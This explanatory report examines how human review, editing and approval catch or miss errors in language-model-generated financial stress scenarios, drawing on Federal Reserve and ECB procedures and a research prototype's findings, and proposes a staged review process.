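# Human Review of AI-Generated Financial Scenarios: What Review, Editing and Approval Catch and What They Miss

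## What a financial scenario is and who approves it

A financial scenario describes an economic or market event, such as a recession, a war or a collapse in house prices, and attaches numbers to it. Banks, investors and supervisors use scenarios to estimate losses. A stress test calculates how much a bank or portfolio would lose if the scenario came true. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses stress-test results in part to set how much capital large banks are legally required to hold. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

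People have written these scenarios for decades. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write them too, quickly and in large numbers. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person reads, corrects and approves the output before anyone relies on it. How many errors reviewers catch depends on what a scenario contains and how an error in it affects the loss figure.

### From story to loss figure

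Take an invented scenario for a small exporting country. A strike closes the ports for five months. Factories run out of parts and lay off workers, imported goods become scarce and expensive, and the central bank raises its interest rate to hold inflation down. This prose account of what happens and why is the narrative. The horizon, meaning the period covered, is one year. The sectors hit hardest are manufacturing, shipping and retail. Then come the numbers:

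| | Baseline | Scenario | Shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic growth | 1.5% | −2.5% | −4.0 pp |
| Inflation | 2.0% | 5.0% | +3.0 pp |
| Central bank interest rate | 3.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 pp |

The baseline is the ordinary forecast, and the shock is the difference between the scenario's value and the baseline, in percentage points (pp). Severity means how bad a scenario is, measured by its shocks or by the losses they cause.

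Suppose a bank has lent €2 billion to manufacturers and owns €1 billion of government bonds. In a normal year, 1% of the loans default and the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan, or €8 million in total. A statistical model fitted to earlier recessions predicts that the 4-point drop in growth would raise the default rate to 4%, which increases the loan loss to €32 million. The higher interest rate also lowers the market value of the bonds. If the bonds lose about 3% of their value for every point that rates rise, the 1.5-point rise causes a loss of €45 million. The total stress loss is €77 million, compared with €8 million in the baseline, and the bank checks whether it has enough capital to absorb the loss.

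Someone who mistook the scenario's 4.5% rate, which is a level, for a shock of 4.5 percentage points would triple the bond loss to €135 million. The error could go unnoticed because the result would look like a harsher scenario. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) describes a research prototype in which language models write the scenarios. To guard against this error, the prototype has the model report both the level and the change, so that one can be checked against the other.

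Banks and investors also measure risk without a story. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has only a small stated probability, here 5%, of exceeding over a stated period. Suppose a portfolio has 100 equally likely outcomes next month. The five worst are losses of €6, €7, €9, €12 and €16 million, and the sixth worst is a loss of €5 million. The VaR is €5 million because only five of the 100 outcomes are worse. Expected Shortfall, also called Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), is the average of those five losses, €10 million. A scenario changes these measures by shifting the whole set of outcomes. If the port strike raised the VaR from €5 million to €20 million, the VaR multiple would be four. Soleimani expresses the effect of scenarios in multiples of this kind.

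Scenarios matter because VaR and similar measures assume that past correlations between economic and financial variables will hold. Risk managers relied on these measures before the 2008 crisis, but the correlations changed sharply during it (Bank of Japan, 2020). Stress tests then spread as a way to examine events that are improbable but credible and very damaging. Most severe scenarios never come true, so reviewers usually can't check them against outcomes and have to rely on history, economic reasoning and the scenario's internal consistency.

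### Who uses scenarios, and how people wrote and approved them

Supervisors are the most visible users of financial scenarios. Toronto Centre's *Supervisory Stress Testing* defines a supervisory stress test as an exercise directed by an authority, in which several institutions face the same shocks at once and the results inform policy or intervention. Banks also write scenarios for their own capital planning. Accountants need them for loan-loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Under the international standard, a bank weights several scenarios by probability, so a 70% chance of losing €20 million and a 30% chance of losing €60 million give a provision of €32 million. In operational-risk workshops, staff from different departments estimate how often a fraud, a cyberattack or a systems failure might happen and what it would cost.

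Some scenarios replay past events, such as the 2008 crisis or the COVID-19 shock, and others are hypothetical. *Forward-Looking Stress Testing Under Macro Scenarios* (2026) cites guidance that a hypothetical scenario for capital planning should target the institution's own weak points and go beyond a generic downturn. At a typical bank, economists and risk staff draft the scenario, specialists from the business lines comment on it, a risk committee debates it, and senior managers or the board approve it. Supervisory rules on model review add further checks.

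At the Federal Reserve, written guides limit the use of judgement in setting scenarios. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes to the Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) sets out the guide for unemployment, under which the rate in the severe scenario rises by 3 to 5 percentage points or to 10%, whichever is higher. A macroeconomic model then takes that unemployment path as given and derives growth, disposable income, inflation and short-term interest rates. The Board of Governors decides the final values.

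The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) gives the best recent view of the scenarios banks produce by themselves. The ECB gave 110 banks an outcome, a fall of at least three percentage points in their main capital ratio, and required them to devise a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. Most did so sensibly. Some, however, calibrated their scenarios crudely, and in some cases the simulated stress had no clear connection to the portfolios most exposed to geopolitical trouble. Others assumed that their balance sheets would keep growing through the crisis. Many planned similar rescue measures, which would work less well if every bank took them at once. The ECB, as an outside reader, found these faults in scenarios that the banks had considered fit to submit.

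Some faults in expert scenarios come from habits of mind such as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. People in a risk workshop also estimate an unfamiliar quantity after hearing a number, perhaps last year's estimate or the chair's opening guess.

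Another bias is over-reliance on recent events, which come to mind easily and so seem more likely than they are. About a quarter of the banks in the ECB exercise named a Middle East conflict that included closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the US, and tension around Taiwan were also common choices. These choices are weak evidence of the bias, because the ECB had asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, and a current conflict may well be that. Statistical tools have a related problem. In the speech *Evidence-based supervision*, Buch (2025), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, describes a "risk assessment paradox" that arises because many analytical tools rely on past data.

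Written guides can offset some of this. Under a guide that the Federal Reserve proposed in 2025, share prices in the severe scenario fall by 50% plus half of their rise over the previous year, with the addition capped at 10 percentage points. After a 16% rise, for example, they fall by 58%. The rule makes the scenario harsher after a good year, when a committee might be inclined to relax. It also makes the scenario easier to predict, which one commenter told the Federal Reserve could make it easier for banks to game the test.

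### Outside comment at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve received that comment because it had begun to show its scenarios to outsiders before using them. On 24 October 2025 it published the proposed scenarios for 2026 and gave the public until 1 December to respond. The severe scenario described a global recession that starts with an abrupt loss of appetite for risk. In the final version, unemployment peaks at 10% (compared with 4.6% in the baseline), house prices fall by about 30%, and share prices fall by about 58%.

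The proposed scenario drew five comments. One commenter called it too severe and said that its variables would interact in an implausible way. Another complaint was that outsiders could not reproduce the numbers, because the proposal had the economy shrinking by 4.8% while the published model seemed to imply about 4.1%. The Federal Reserve replied that its model also used inputs from the baseline forecast, and it published the missing details. Another reader found a plus sign that should have been a minus in a published equation. The error was only in the documentation, and the model that produced the scenario had the correct sign. There was also an objection that the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, stayed near its peak in the scenario for longer than it ever had in reality. The Federal Reserve conceded that a faster decline might fit history well but kept its own path,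 partly to match the narrative of a long recession.

The final scenarios were "substantially similar" to the proposed ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). The fall in share prices grew from 54% to 58%, although a commenter had already found it too steep. Five comments are a small sample, but they suggest a pattern. The Board made a correction or gave a fuller explanation when readers could check something by calculation, but when they disputed plausibility or severity, it weighed the argument and largely kept its own judgement.

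One commenter opposed the whole procedure, arguing that banks could influence the severity of their own test and that scenarios would become more repetitive and more closely tied to past events. The Federal Reserve went ahead, and on 30 September 2026 its Board voted 6–1 to seek comment on scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Under the 2025 proposal, as summarized by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Federal Reserve would publish scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comment, and publish final versions by 15 February.

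The final rules stay close to that proposal, according to 鲍's report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. The Federal Reserve expects year-to-year swings in capital requirements to shrink by about half. Bank lobby groups welcomed the openness, while Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would weaken the test and thereby make banks less resilient. Outside review can catch mistakes, but it also gives the banks being tested a say in how hard the test is.

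### What a language model drafts, and who uses one

Scenarios from Soleimani's prototype have much the same parts as the port-strike example. The prompt contains official forecasts for a country, optional recent news headlines, and instructions to write a severe but coherent scenario for the last quarter of 2027. The model returns a title, figures for growth, inflation and the interest rate, a rationale and a list of vulnerable sectors. Seven countries, 30 variants of the prompt and four combinations of background material make 840 scenarios for each model tested.

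A workshop could not produce that many scenarios, and the volume is much of the appeal. Soleimani argues that designing scenarios by hand is laborious and hard to extend across countries and portfolios, and that econometric systems adapt slowly to new information. These systems also struggle with pandemics, supply-chain failures and other rare disruptions that lie outside the data used to fit them. There is also demand for variety. The ECB concluded from its exercise that banks should consider multiple scenarios, and Lai (2026), in *CROs urged to use 'creative' stress tests for interconnected risks*, reported a similar call to chief risk officers at an industry conference. Soleimani pictures the output as a menu of scenarios that a risk committee would screen and edit, adding some to the bank's library.

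Actual use is much harder to document. Soleimani's system is a research prototype that has not been benchmarked against banks' own scenario libraries. *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026), from the International Monetary Fund, compared language models with economists and found that the models were 71–75% accurate on ratings and had an optimistic bias. The models analysed economic conditions, a task related to writing a scenario but easier to score. A trade publication from Informa describes banks as exploring generative AI for complex stress scenarios that combine human judgement with data. Hughes (2025), writing for a risk managers' association, was reminded of the technology's potential during a stress-testing project at a major European bank, but also compares it to a new employee who is not yet trustworthy.

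On supervisors' use of AI, *US Fed reveals its five use cases for generative AI* mentions coding, content generation and the cleaning of unstructured data, which are quite different from scenario design. None of these accounts identifies a bank or supervisor that has approved a model-written scenario and used it in an official stress test. Banks seldom publish how they draft internal scenarios, so they could be using models for this much more than the public evidence shows.

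Those who adopt the technology will probably rely on human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must check AI output before it is used and may edit or reject it. A 2026 survey of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, cited in *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, found that few formally evaluate how well such controls work for generative AI.

The reviewer of the port-strike scenario can accept, edit or reject it. Accepting it passes the text and numbers on unchanged, including any errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, makes reviewers more likely to accept a flawed scenario. Editing can fix an error or introduce one. For example, a reviewer who raises inflation from 5% to 8% should also ask whether the central bank would still stop raising interest rates at 4.5%. Rejecting the scenario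 keeps a bad one out of the stress test, but a reviewer who finds a five-month port closure far-fetched may discard the kind of rare event the bank wanted the model to supply.

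## What goes wrong in scenarios written by language models

A reviewer who has to accept, edit or reject a scenario needs to know which errors to expect. The most detailed evidence comes from Soleimani, who built a prototype and tested it on the G7 countries. Soleimani published the first results in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in October 2026. A reviewer can find some of the errors by reading a single scenario carefully. Finding the others requires comparing many scenarios, recalculating the figures or bringing in outside data, and most of the errors that changed the loss figures were of this second kind.

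### How the prototype makes a scenario

The process starts with a profile of one country. Its baseline consists of forecasts for growth, inflation and the short-term interest rate from the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026. The system can add profiles of economically similar countries and up to 20 recent news headlines. Switching each addition on or off gives four settings.

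The theme then comes from a prompt template, a reusable instruction from which the model writes a family of similar scenarios. Soleimani wrote 30 templates, on subjects such as a cyberattack, a credit crisis, a trade disruption and a crash in commodity prices. Eight are for a contained downturn, 17 for a severe one and five for a systemic crisis. Each also includes a severity band, a range for how far growth should fall below the baseline. The model must give both a level and a change for each of the three variables.

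Software subtracts the baseline from each level to get the shock. An automatic rule, called a plausibility gate, rejects scenarios whose values are out of range or contradict each other. The remaining shocks are used to calculate losses for two simple portfolios of US investment funds, and the result is a VaR multiple.

Soleimani made two identical runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and one with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Another GPT run used templates without severity bands. Each run was meant to produce all 840 scenarios.

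| Run | Accepted scenarios | Average VaR multiple | Variance explained by template | Variance explained by country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 838 | 4.06 | 87% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, repeated | 838 | 4.06 | 87% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, no severity bands | 840 | 3.36 | 64% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 744 | 4.28 | 40% | 9% |

The last two columns refer to the main portfolio. Each percentage measures how much of the variation in loss multiples one factor explains after removing the effects of the other factors, so the percentages in a row can add up to more than 100.

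### Errors that show in a single scenario

A reader with economic training can check whether a scenario is coherent. Language models occasionally invent links between economic variables or misread a headline, as Soleimani warned in the first version. Two of the prototype's Canadian scenarios describe a financial crisis that spreads from the US, but they differ in a way a reader could question. In the 2026 scenario, the Bank of Canada cuts its interest rate from 2.25% to 1.25%. In the 2025 scenario, which came from the older GPT-5-mini, the economy shrinks by 0.8% and inflation drops to 1.6%, yet the policy rate peaks at around 5.75%, supposedly to defend the Canadian dollar. Central banks have raised rates in a crisis to protect a currency, but an economist would want a better reason for doing so in Canada with inflation below target. The automatic screening passed this scenario with a score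 of 3 out of 5.

Experts can also recognise a wrong number when they know roughly what it should be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports a small test in which the researchers falsified estimates in a risk scenario and showed it to one of their cybersecurity reviewers. The expert objected to three false estimates. The researchers concluded that their review process works, "at least in the cyber realm". One person's performance is weak evidence for that, and the task was quite different from reviewing financial scenarios. Cybersecurity reviewers can use past incident rates, whereas someone reading about a once-in-a-generation recession has few comparable cases.

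Omissions are harder to notice because the text reads smoothly without the missing part. Soleimani lists several mechanisms that the first version's automatic checks didn't cover, including the defence of a currency, strain in government bond markets and links between countries. These links matter in a G7 exercise because the prototype writes each country's scenario separately, and the American recession in the Canadian scenario may not match the one in the American scenario. A reviewer who receives only the Canadian file can't tell whether the two match.

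Soleimani found only a weak link between how severe a narrative sounds and how severe its numbers are, so reading the narrative also does little to help reviewers catch numbers that are too large or too small.

### Errors that only a comparison shows

GPT-5.6-luna mostly took the depth of each recession from the template, though someone reading a single scenario could reasonably assume that the model chose it to suit the story. At each level of severity, the average growth shock was within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the prescribed band, and individual scenarios typically differed from that average by only 0.25 to 0.60 points. If the band ran from 3 to 5 points below the baseline, for instance, the average scenario would be between 3.8 and 4.2 points below it. This explains why the choice of template accounts for about 87% of the variance in the loss multiples.

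Soleimani tested the explanation by deleting the bands from all 30 templates and running GPT again. The recessions became 1.6 percentage points milder on average and varied less than half as much, and the loss multiples fell by 15–17%. Templates still explained 64% of the variance, presumably because a global liquidity crisis and a labour shortage call for different numbers even when none are prescribed. This was one run of one model, so other models might produce more severe scenarios without the bands.

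A prescribed severity isn't a fault in itself. Supervisors also set the severity of official stress tests and leave banks to work out the consequences. Soleimani recommends using language models in much the same way, to supply the story, the exposed sectors and the response of inflation and interest rates. It would be a mistake to treat the depth of the recession as the model's independent judgement, because the template sets it. A reviewer who finds a scenario too mild or too harsh has to raise that with whoever wrote the template, which may not be in the file the reviewer receives.

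Llama-3.1-8B kept to the bands much less closely. Its scenarios varied four to seven times as much as GPT's within the same level of severity, but recalculation showed that the arithmetic behind that variety was poor. A bank that wants a varied library might mistake this variety for an advantage.

Comparing scenarios also reveals repetition. All ten of the worst scenarios in the revised study came from one template, so a committee that asked for the ten worst would read ten versions of the same story. In the original study, the ten worst came from five templates, with three from a commodity-price crash and three from a new epidemic, but their CVaR multiples were so close (1.31 to 1.35) that the ranking was nearly a tie. In the revised study, the commodity-price crash is one of the eight templates that specify only a contained downturn. The kinds of event that rank as worst can therefore depend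 on a label the designer assigned beforehand.

The two identical GPT runs shared only 54% of their individual growth shocks and 57% of their titles, yet their average VaR multiples were 4.058 and 4.064. A bank that asks the system to reproduce an approved scenario will often get a different one, so it has to store the approved text and numbers. Averages over the whole set seem much more dependable, though two runs can't establish how dependable. The first version of the paper called one of its runs "deterministic". The revised version rejects that description for these models, because the GPT-5 family accepts only a setting that leaves some randomness in the choice of words.

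Some of the variation can enter before the model writes anything. To choose its 20 headlines, the system turns each candidate headline into a list of numbers, groups similar headlines and takes one from each group. Calculating the numbers on a graphics chip instead of an ordinary processor changes them by about one part in ten million. In a test, a change of that size replaced four of the 20 headlines. The news service also added articles over time, so a second request for the same dates returned different results. Soleimani dealt with both problems by saving the headlines once and reusing them. A reviewer who saw only the finished scenarios would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

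Adding news headlines had little effect on losses. The effect on the main loss calculation was not statistically detectable in the GPT runs with severity bands, and it was small for Llama and for GPT without the bands. A narrative that mentions last week's events may look better informed, but its numbers may be much the same as without the news.

Other generators may also be sensitive to wording. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) describes a system in which language models play traders and attackers in a simulated market for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady price. The paper lists prompt sensitivity and model drift, a change in the model's behaviour, as possible weaknesses. This agrees with Soleimani's findings, but the paper raises these weaknesses as a caution and does not report measurements of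 them.

Language models also make the simulation slow. One step takes 45 to 90 seconds with them and milliseconds with conventional random sampling. For their large experiments, the researchers therefore used simple programs that imitate the models' behaviour with a thousandth of the computation. If the imitation is inaccurate, the error affects every large-scale result, and a reviewer could find it only by running the real models on the same cases. The researchers leave a full run with language models to future work.

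### Errors that recalculation exposes

The simplest recalculation subtracts the baseline from the level and compares the result with the stated change. The two agreed in every GPT-5.6-luna scenario. For Llama-3.1-8B, they differed by more than 0.5 percentage points (pp) on at least one variable in 89.5% of accepted scenarios, and the median discrepancy was 1.70 pp.

In an invented example, baseline growth is 1.5%, and a model reports scenario growth of −2.5% and a change from baseline of −2.3 points. The correct change is −4.0 points. A reader could miss this kind of error because either change would fit a story about a recession.

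The loss estimate then depends on which number the bank uses. Llama's average VaR multiple was 4.28 when calculated from its levels, higher than GPT's. It fell to 3.99 when Soleimani used the stated changes, slightly lower than GPT's. So Llama appears to write harsher scenarios than GPT only because it got a subtraction wrong. The 90% failure rate is weak evidence about current models, because Llama-3.1-8B is small and more than two years old, and the newer GPT made no such errors. A bank that prefers to run a small open model on its own computers, perhaps for confidentiality, will probably still need the check.

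The same recalculation nearly eliminated the differences between countries in Llama's results. Country explained 9% of the variance in loss multiples when shocks were calculated from the levels, and about 1% when the stated changes were used. Suppose a model writes growth of −2.5% for two countries whose baselines are 2.0% and 0.5%. Subtracting the baselines gives shocks of −4.5 pp and −3.0 pp. The first country looks more vulnerable, but only because forecasters had expected it to grow faster. Country differences in the revised study largely reflect the baselines, and the loss calculation adds no local detail because every scenario is applied to the same US funds. A reviewer who reads that one country suffers more than another should check whether they differ in anything other than the forecast.

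Mistaking a level for a shock does more damage still. The revised version warns against doing this with interest rates, and the 2026 Canadian scenario shows what would happen:

| | Baseline | Level in the scenario | Correct shock | Level misread as a shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic growth | 1.9% | −3.8% | −5.7 pp | −3.8 pp |
| Inflation | 2.1% | 1.4% | −0.7 pp | +1.4 pp |
| Interest rate | 2.25% | 1.25% | −1.0 pp | +1.25 pp |

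The misreading makes the recession milder, and it turns falling inflation into rising inflation and a rate cut into a rate rise.

The first version of the study may contain this error. It reported "clear country structure" in the shocks, with interest rates rising by an average of 4.64 pp for the US, 5.02 pp for the UK and 1.33 pp for Japan. The Federal Reserve's policy rate was between 4.25% and 4.5% in the spring of 2025, so the US shock, taken literally, would have raised it to about 9% in scenarios where growth supposedly fell by only 1.4 pp.

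More likely, many of these "shocks" were levels rather than changes, though this is an inference from the published figures. In one of its calculations, the first version builds the shocks from the data fields for growth, inflation and the interest rate. Those fields hold levels in its printed Canadian example, where the interest-rate field contains 5.75 and the narrative has the rate peaking at around 5.75%. The growth figures also suggest levels. The mildest growth "shock" is exactly −0.80 in all seven countries, which would be a strange coincidence if someone had subtracted seven different baselines. However, a few of the interest-rate figures are negative, down to −0.75 for the US. Those look more like changes, so the model may have mixed levels and changes in one field.

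If the inference is right, the "clear country structure" in interest rates mostly reflects the fact that American rates are higher than Japanese ones. The growth shocks would also be too small, by roughly the baseline growth rate. Reading the narratives wouldn't have caught this, since the Canadian narrative correctly gave 5.75% as a level. Adding the average "shock" to the current policy rate would have revealed the problem within a minute.

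### Errors that only outside data can settle

A scenario can be coherent and correctly calculated and still have the wrong severity. GPT-5.6-luna wrote mild recessions when it had no severity bands and followed the bands when it was given them, but Soleimani doesn't know which set of scenarios is closer to a plausible crisis. The study doesn't establish that the scenarios are good. Soleimani suggests testing this by having a model write scenarios for a past period and scoring them against what happened, or by asking experts to rate them.

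The loss multiples assume that share prices fall by 3.5% for every percentage point of growth that a scenario takes away. Soleimani tried to estimate this figure from 43 quarters of US data, but chose 3.5% by hand because the estimate had the wrong sign and too wide a margin of error to be usable. With 2% instead, GPT's average VaR multiple falls from 4.06 to 3.48, and with 5% it rises to 4.61. Adding bands to the prompt raised the multiple from 3.36 to 4.06, so this assumption, which is made outside the language model, affects the multiple about as much as the prompt's wording does.

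This means comparisons with real crises can easily mislead. The first version put the 2008 crisis at about 3.5 times the ordinary VaR and its own GPT scenarios at roughly 1.5 times, which it described as "moderate stress". The revised scenarios come out near the 2008 figure. Soleimani attributes the closeness to the choice of 3.5%, but a reviewer might take it as a sign of realism. The language model, the templates and the loss calculation all changed between the versions, so readers can't tell from the published averages how much each contributed to the increase.

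The ECB describes a better way to judge severity, which is to measure how far out a scenario lies in the tail of the range of outcomes from a forecasting model. Current financial risks widen or narrow that range, so the same recession can count as less extreme when the financial system is already fragile. The ECB also insists on separating a scenario's severity from banks' losses. Higher interest rates, for example, can hurt the economy while widening the gap between what banks earn on loans and what they pay on deposits. By that standard, a loss multiple is a poor measure of severity because it depends on the portfolio as well as the scenario.

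Statistical generators offer another benchmark. *MuSE* (Bräutigam, Figueres and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine that produces large numbers of scenarios inspired by past crises and projects how much capital euro-area banks would lose in each. Scenarios that began with a stock-market fall or a government-debt crisis appeared to threaten the banks most. A bank could compare a model-written scenario with such a collection to see whether its numbers are unusual. Past crises also anchor these scenarios, whereas GPT's had no such anchor once the severity bands were removed. Statistical generators are probably weaker on events without a precedent, which are a large part of the reason for using a language model.

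Outside data can also introduce bad inputs. Soleimani worked with clean, frozen forecasts, whereas a bank's files may contain old figures or reports that disagree. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, tested the effect of such flaws on a related task. Language models used figures such as capital ratio, liquidity and bad loans to assess the risks facing a bank. They received 50 clean prompts and 500 altered versions with added contradictory claims, excess detail, ambiguous references and out-of-date reporting periods. The study tried five arrangements, from a single model to teams of models that debated or voted. An automatic judge's scores for answer quality were 32–35% lower on the altered prompts.

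The arrangement that combined three independent analysts scored highest on clean prompts (0.84 out of 1) but lowest on altered ones (0.54). Part of the overall drop may come from the scoring, because the judge deducted points for ignoring contradictions and stale dates, which were presumably rare in the clean prompts. The task was also to analyse a bank's condition, which is easier to check against the input than an imagined recession. Even so, the result suggests that a scenario built from a messy file deserves more suspicion than one built from Soleimani's tidy profiles.

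A stale baseline is especially easy to miss because the subtraction is still correct, so the reviewer has to look up the current forecast to notice the error. Soleimani's sensitivity tests indicate how much the baseline can affect results. With the scenarios unchanged, lowering the baseline interest rate by one point raises GPT's average VaR multiple from 4.06 to 4.31, and raising the baseline by one point reduces the multiple to 3.81.

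### When many banks use similar prompts

Two banks that use the same scenario software and templates may get scenarios that look different but are about equally severe. In Soleimani's pair of identical GPT runs, the closest thing to an experiment on this, nearly half of the titles differed but the average loss multiples were almost the same. A reviewer at either bank would therefore see a library that looked like the bank's own work. Soleimani argues that if the severity comes from the prompt, widespread use of similar prompts could make scenarios across the financial system converge much more than their narratives suggest. Banks would then prepare for crises of the same depth and might be unprepared for the same alternatives.

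Even a careful reviewer at one bank could not detect this, because the evidence is in other banks' files. Changing the model may help less than hoped. On identical templates, Llama's average VaR multiple was only about 5% higher than GPT's, although its individual scenarios varied much more. Soleimani recommends varied prompts and expert adjustments alongside varied models.

The argument is untested, since nobody has published a comparison of model-written scenarios from several banks. The harm may also be limited. Supervisors deliberately give every bank the same scenario in official stress tests so that the results are comparable. Identical scenarios also don't produce identical losses. In the first version of the study, the choice of portfolio explained more of the variation in loss multiples than the template did, and real banks differ far more than two portfolios of US funds do.

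Convergence does the most harm where a bank is supposed to search for its own weak points, as in the ECB's geopolitical exercise. The Strait of Hormuz was a popular choice in that exercise, which shows that scenarios can cluster around a few themes even when each bank writes its own. The ECB could see the clustering because it had all the submissions, but nobody sees all the scenarios that banks write only for internal use.

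## How review, editing and approval are organised

No single reader can catch all of these errors, but a bank can divide the work among several people and give each different material. No bank appears to have published a complete procedure for model-written scenarios, so the eight stages in the table combine the way banks already draft and approve scenarios with Soleimani's prototype and supervisors' advice on reviewing models and AI.

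| Stage | What the person sees | What the person may change | What goes on record | Errors the stage can catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Request | Purpose, portfolio, current baseline | Theme, horizon, severity band, prompt template | Who asked, why, and the date of the baseline | Unsuitable theme, stale baseline, unintended severity |
| 2. Generation | Nothing until the model finishes | Nothing | Full prompt, background material, model version, settings, raw output | None, but later stages need the record |
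| 3. Automatic screening | Passes, failures and the reasons | Nothing, except for the specialists who maintain the rules | Every result, including rejections | Missing values, values out of range, contradictions that the rules cover |
| 4. Expert edit | Narrative, numbers, baseline, screening result | Text and numbers | Old value, new value, reason, name, time | Faulty economic reasoning, numbers that don't fit the story |
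| 5. Independent challenge | Draft, edited version, edit log, template, similar scenarios, losses | Nothing directly, but the challenger can block the scenario or send it back | Objections and replies | Mistakes the editor missed or made, repetition, severity that comes from the template |
| 6. Committee approval | Summary, losses, open objections | Nothing directly, but members can accept, reject or return the scenario | Decision, conditions, dissent | Poor fit with the bank's business, gaps in the whole set |
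| 7. Freezing | The complete approved file | Nothing | A locked copy with a version number | A mismatch between the approved version and the one in use |
| 8. Re-review | The frozen version beside new data | The scenario's status: renew it, retire it or request a new version | Date, trigger, decision | Outdated baseline or assumptions |

### From the request to an edited draft

The request for a scenario already determines much of the result. Suppose the risk department wants the port-strike scenario and picks a template that puts growth 3 to 5 percentage points below the baseline. Whoever set that range largely decided how deep the recession would be, so the file should record that person's name and reasons. The template also needs its own review, since a mistake in it will affect every scenario the model writes from it.

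Nobody intervenes while the model is writing. The bank should save the raw output before anyone screens or edits it, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether a strange number came from the model or from a person.

A plausibility gate then removes drafts that break its rules, but it can't catch an error that no rule describes. Soleimani's gate accepted hundreds of Llama scenarios in which the level was inconsistent with the stated change. A gate can also reject plausible drafts. If its rules allow only values that have occurred before, it will discard drafts that describe unprecedented events. These mistakes are harder to notice because nobody normally reads the rejected drafts, so someone should occasionally read a sample of them.

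The port-strike scenario passes the gate and goes to an economist, who thinks that scarce imports would push prices up further than the draft assumes. The edit log then contains three entries:

| Field | Draft | Edited | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation, level | 5.0% | 6.0% | Imported food and fuel run short |
| Inflation, change from baseline | +3.0 pp | +4.0 pp | Follows from the new level |
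| Interest rate, level | 4.5% | 5.5% | The central bank responds to higher inflation |

The economist has forgotten to update the stated change in the interest rate, which is still +1.5 points. It should now be +2.5 points, because the baseline is 3.0% and the new rate is 5.5%. If the loss calculation uses the stated change, the committee will see the new rate alongside the old bond loss of €45 million, when the loss should be €75 million. The first screening couldn't have caught this because the draft was still consistent at that point. The bank therefore has to run the automatic checks again after every edit.

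The reasons in the log are as useful as the values. A colleague who doubts that food and fuel would run short can question that assumption directly, instead of arguing about whether 6% feels too high.

### Independent challenge

Bank supervisors define "effective challenge" as critical review by people with the independence, skill and standing to force changes. The term became standard through 2011 US guidance on model risk, the risk that decisions based on a model's output will cause financial harm. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators jointly issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps all three conditions.

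The most skilled reviewer may not be independent. The bank's head of manufacturing lending probably knows best how long factories can run without imported parts. But a harsh port strike scenario makes that department's loans look riskier, so the head of lending should advise the economist and leave the challenge to someone else. A reviewer's standing matters most when a deadline is close. A junior analyst who finds the missing percentage point may be unable to keep the scenario from going to the committee.

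The challenger should be able to block a scenario or return it, but not rewrite it. A challenger who changes the numbers becomes a second editor, and nobody independent has checked those changes.

This stage is also the best place to compare scenarios with each other. An editor who reads ten versions of the same story one at a time might approve them all, but a challenger with a list of their templates would see the repetition immediately. It also helps to compare scenarios with those from other sources. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that coordinates financial authorities internationally, recommends benchmarking when there are too few real outcomes to test an AI system against. Benchmarking works best against a system that uses different data or methods, which for scenarios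 could be a statistical generator fitted to past crises.

Supervisors differ somewhat on how separate the challenger must be. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) advises firms to have staff who took no part in designing an AI system monitor it after deployment. The US regulators put less weight on organisational separation and more on the rigour of the review. A small bank with two economists may find the American approach easier to follow. But if one of them wrote the template and edited the scenario, only the other can provide an independent challenge.

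### Approval, freezing and re-review

A committee with many scenarios on its agenda will probably see only a summary of each, so it is unlikely to catch subtraction errors. Its members know the bank's plans, so they can ask whether a port closure still matters if the bank is about to sell its shipping loans. They can also ask what the whole set of scenarios is missing, but for that they need to know which drafts the reviewers rejected. If reviewers rejected 20 of 30 drafts as far-fetched, the remaining ten may all describe ordinary recessions.

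Committees also edit scenarios. If a member asks for a slightly deeper recession and the chair agrees, the growth figure changes after it has already passed the economist, the gate and the challenger. Sending the new figure back through screening and challenge may take a few days, but without that step the committee's change gets less review than any earlier one.

Under the Federal Reserve guidance, an urgent business need can justify using a model before its validation is complete, provided that the bank tells users about the limitations and considers restricting or closely monitoring the use. A committee could treat scenarios the same way. When a war breaks out, for example, it might allow a scenario that no one has challenged yet to be used for internal discussion but not for capital planning.

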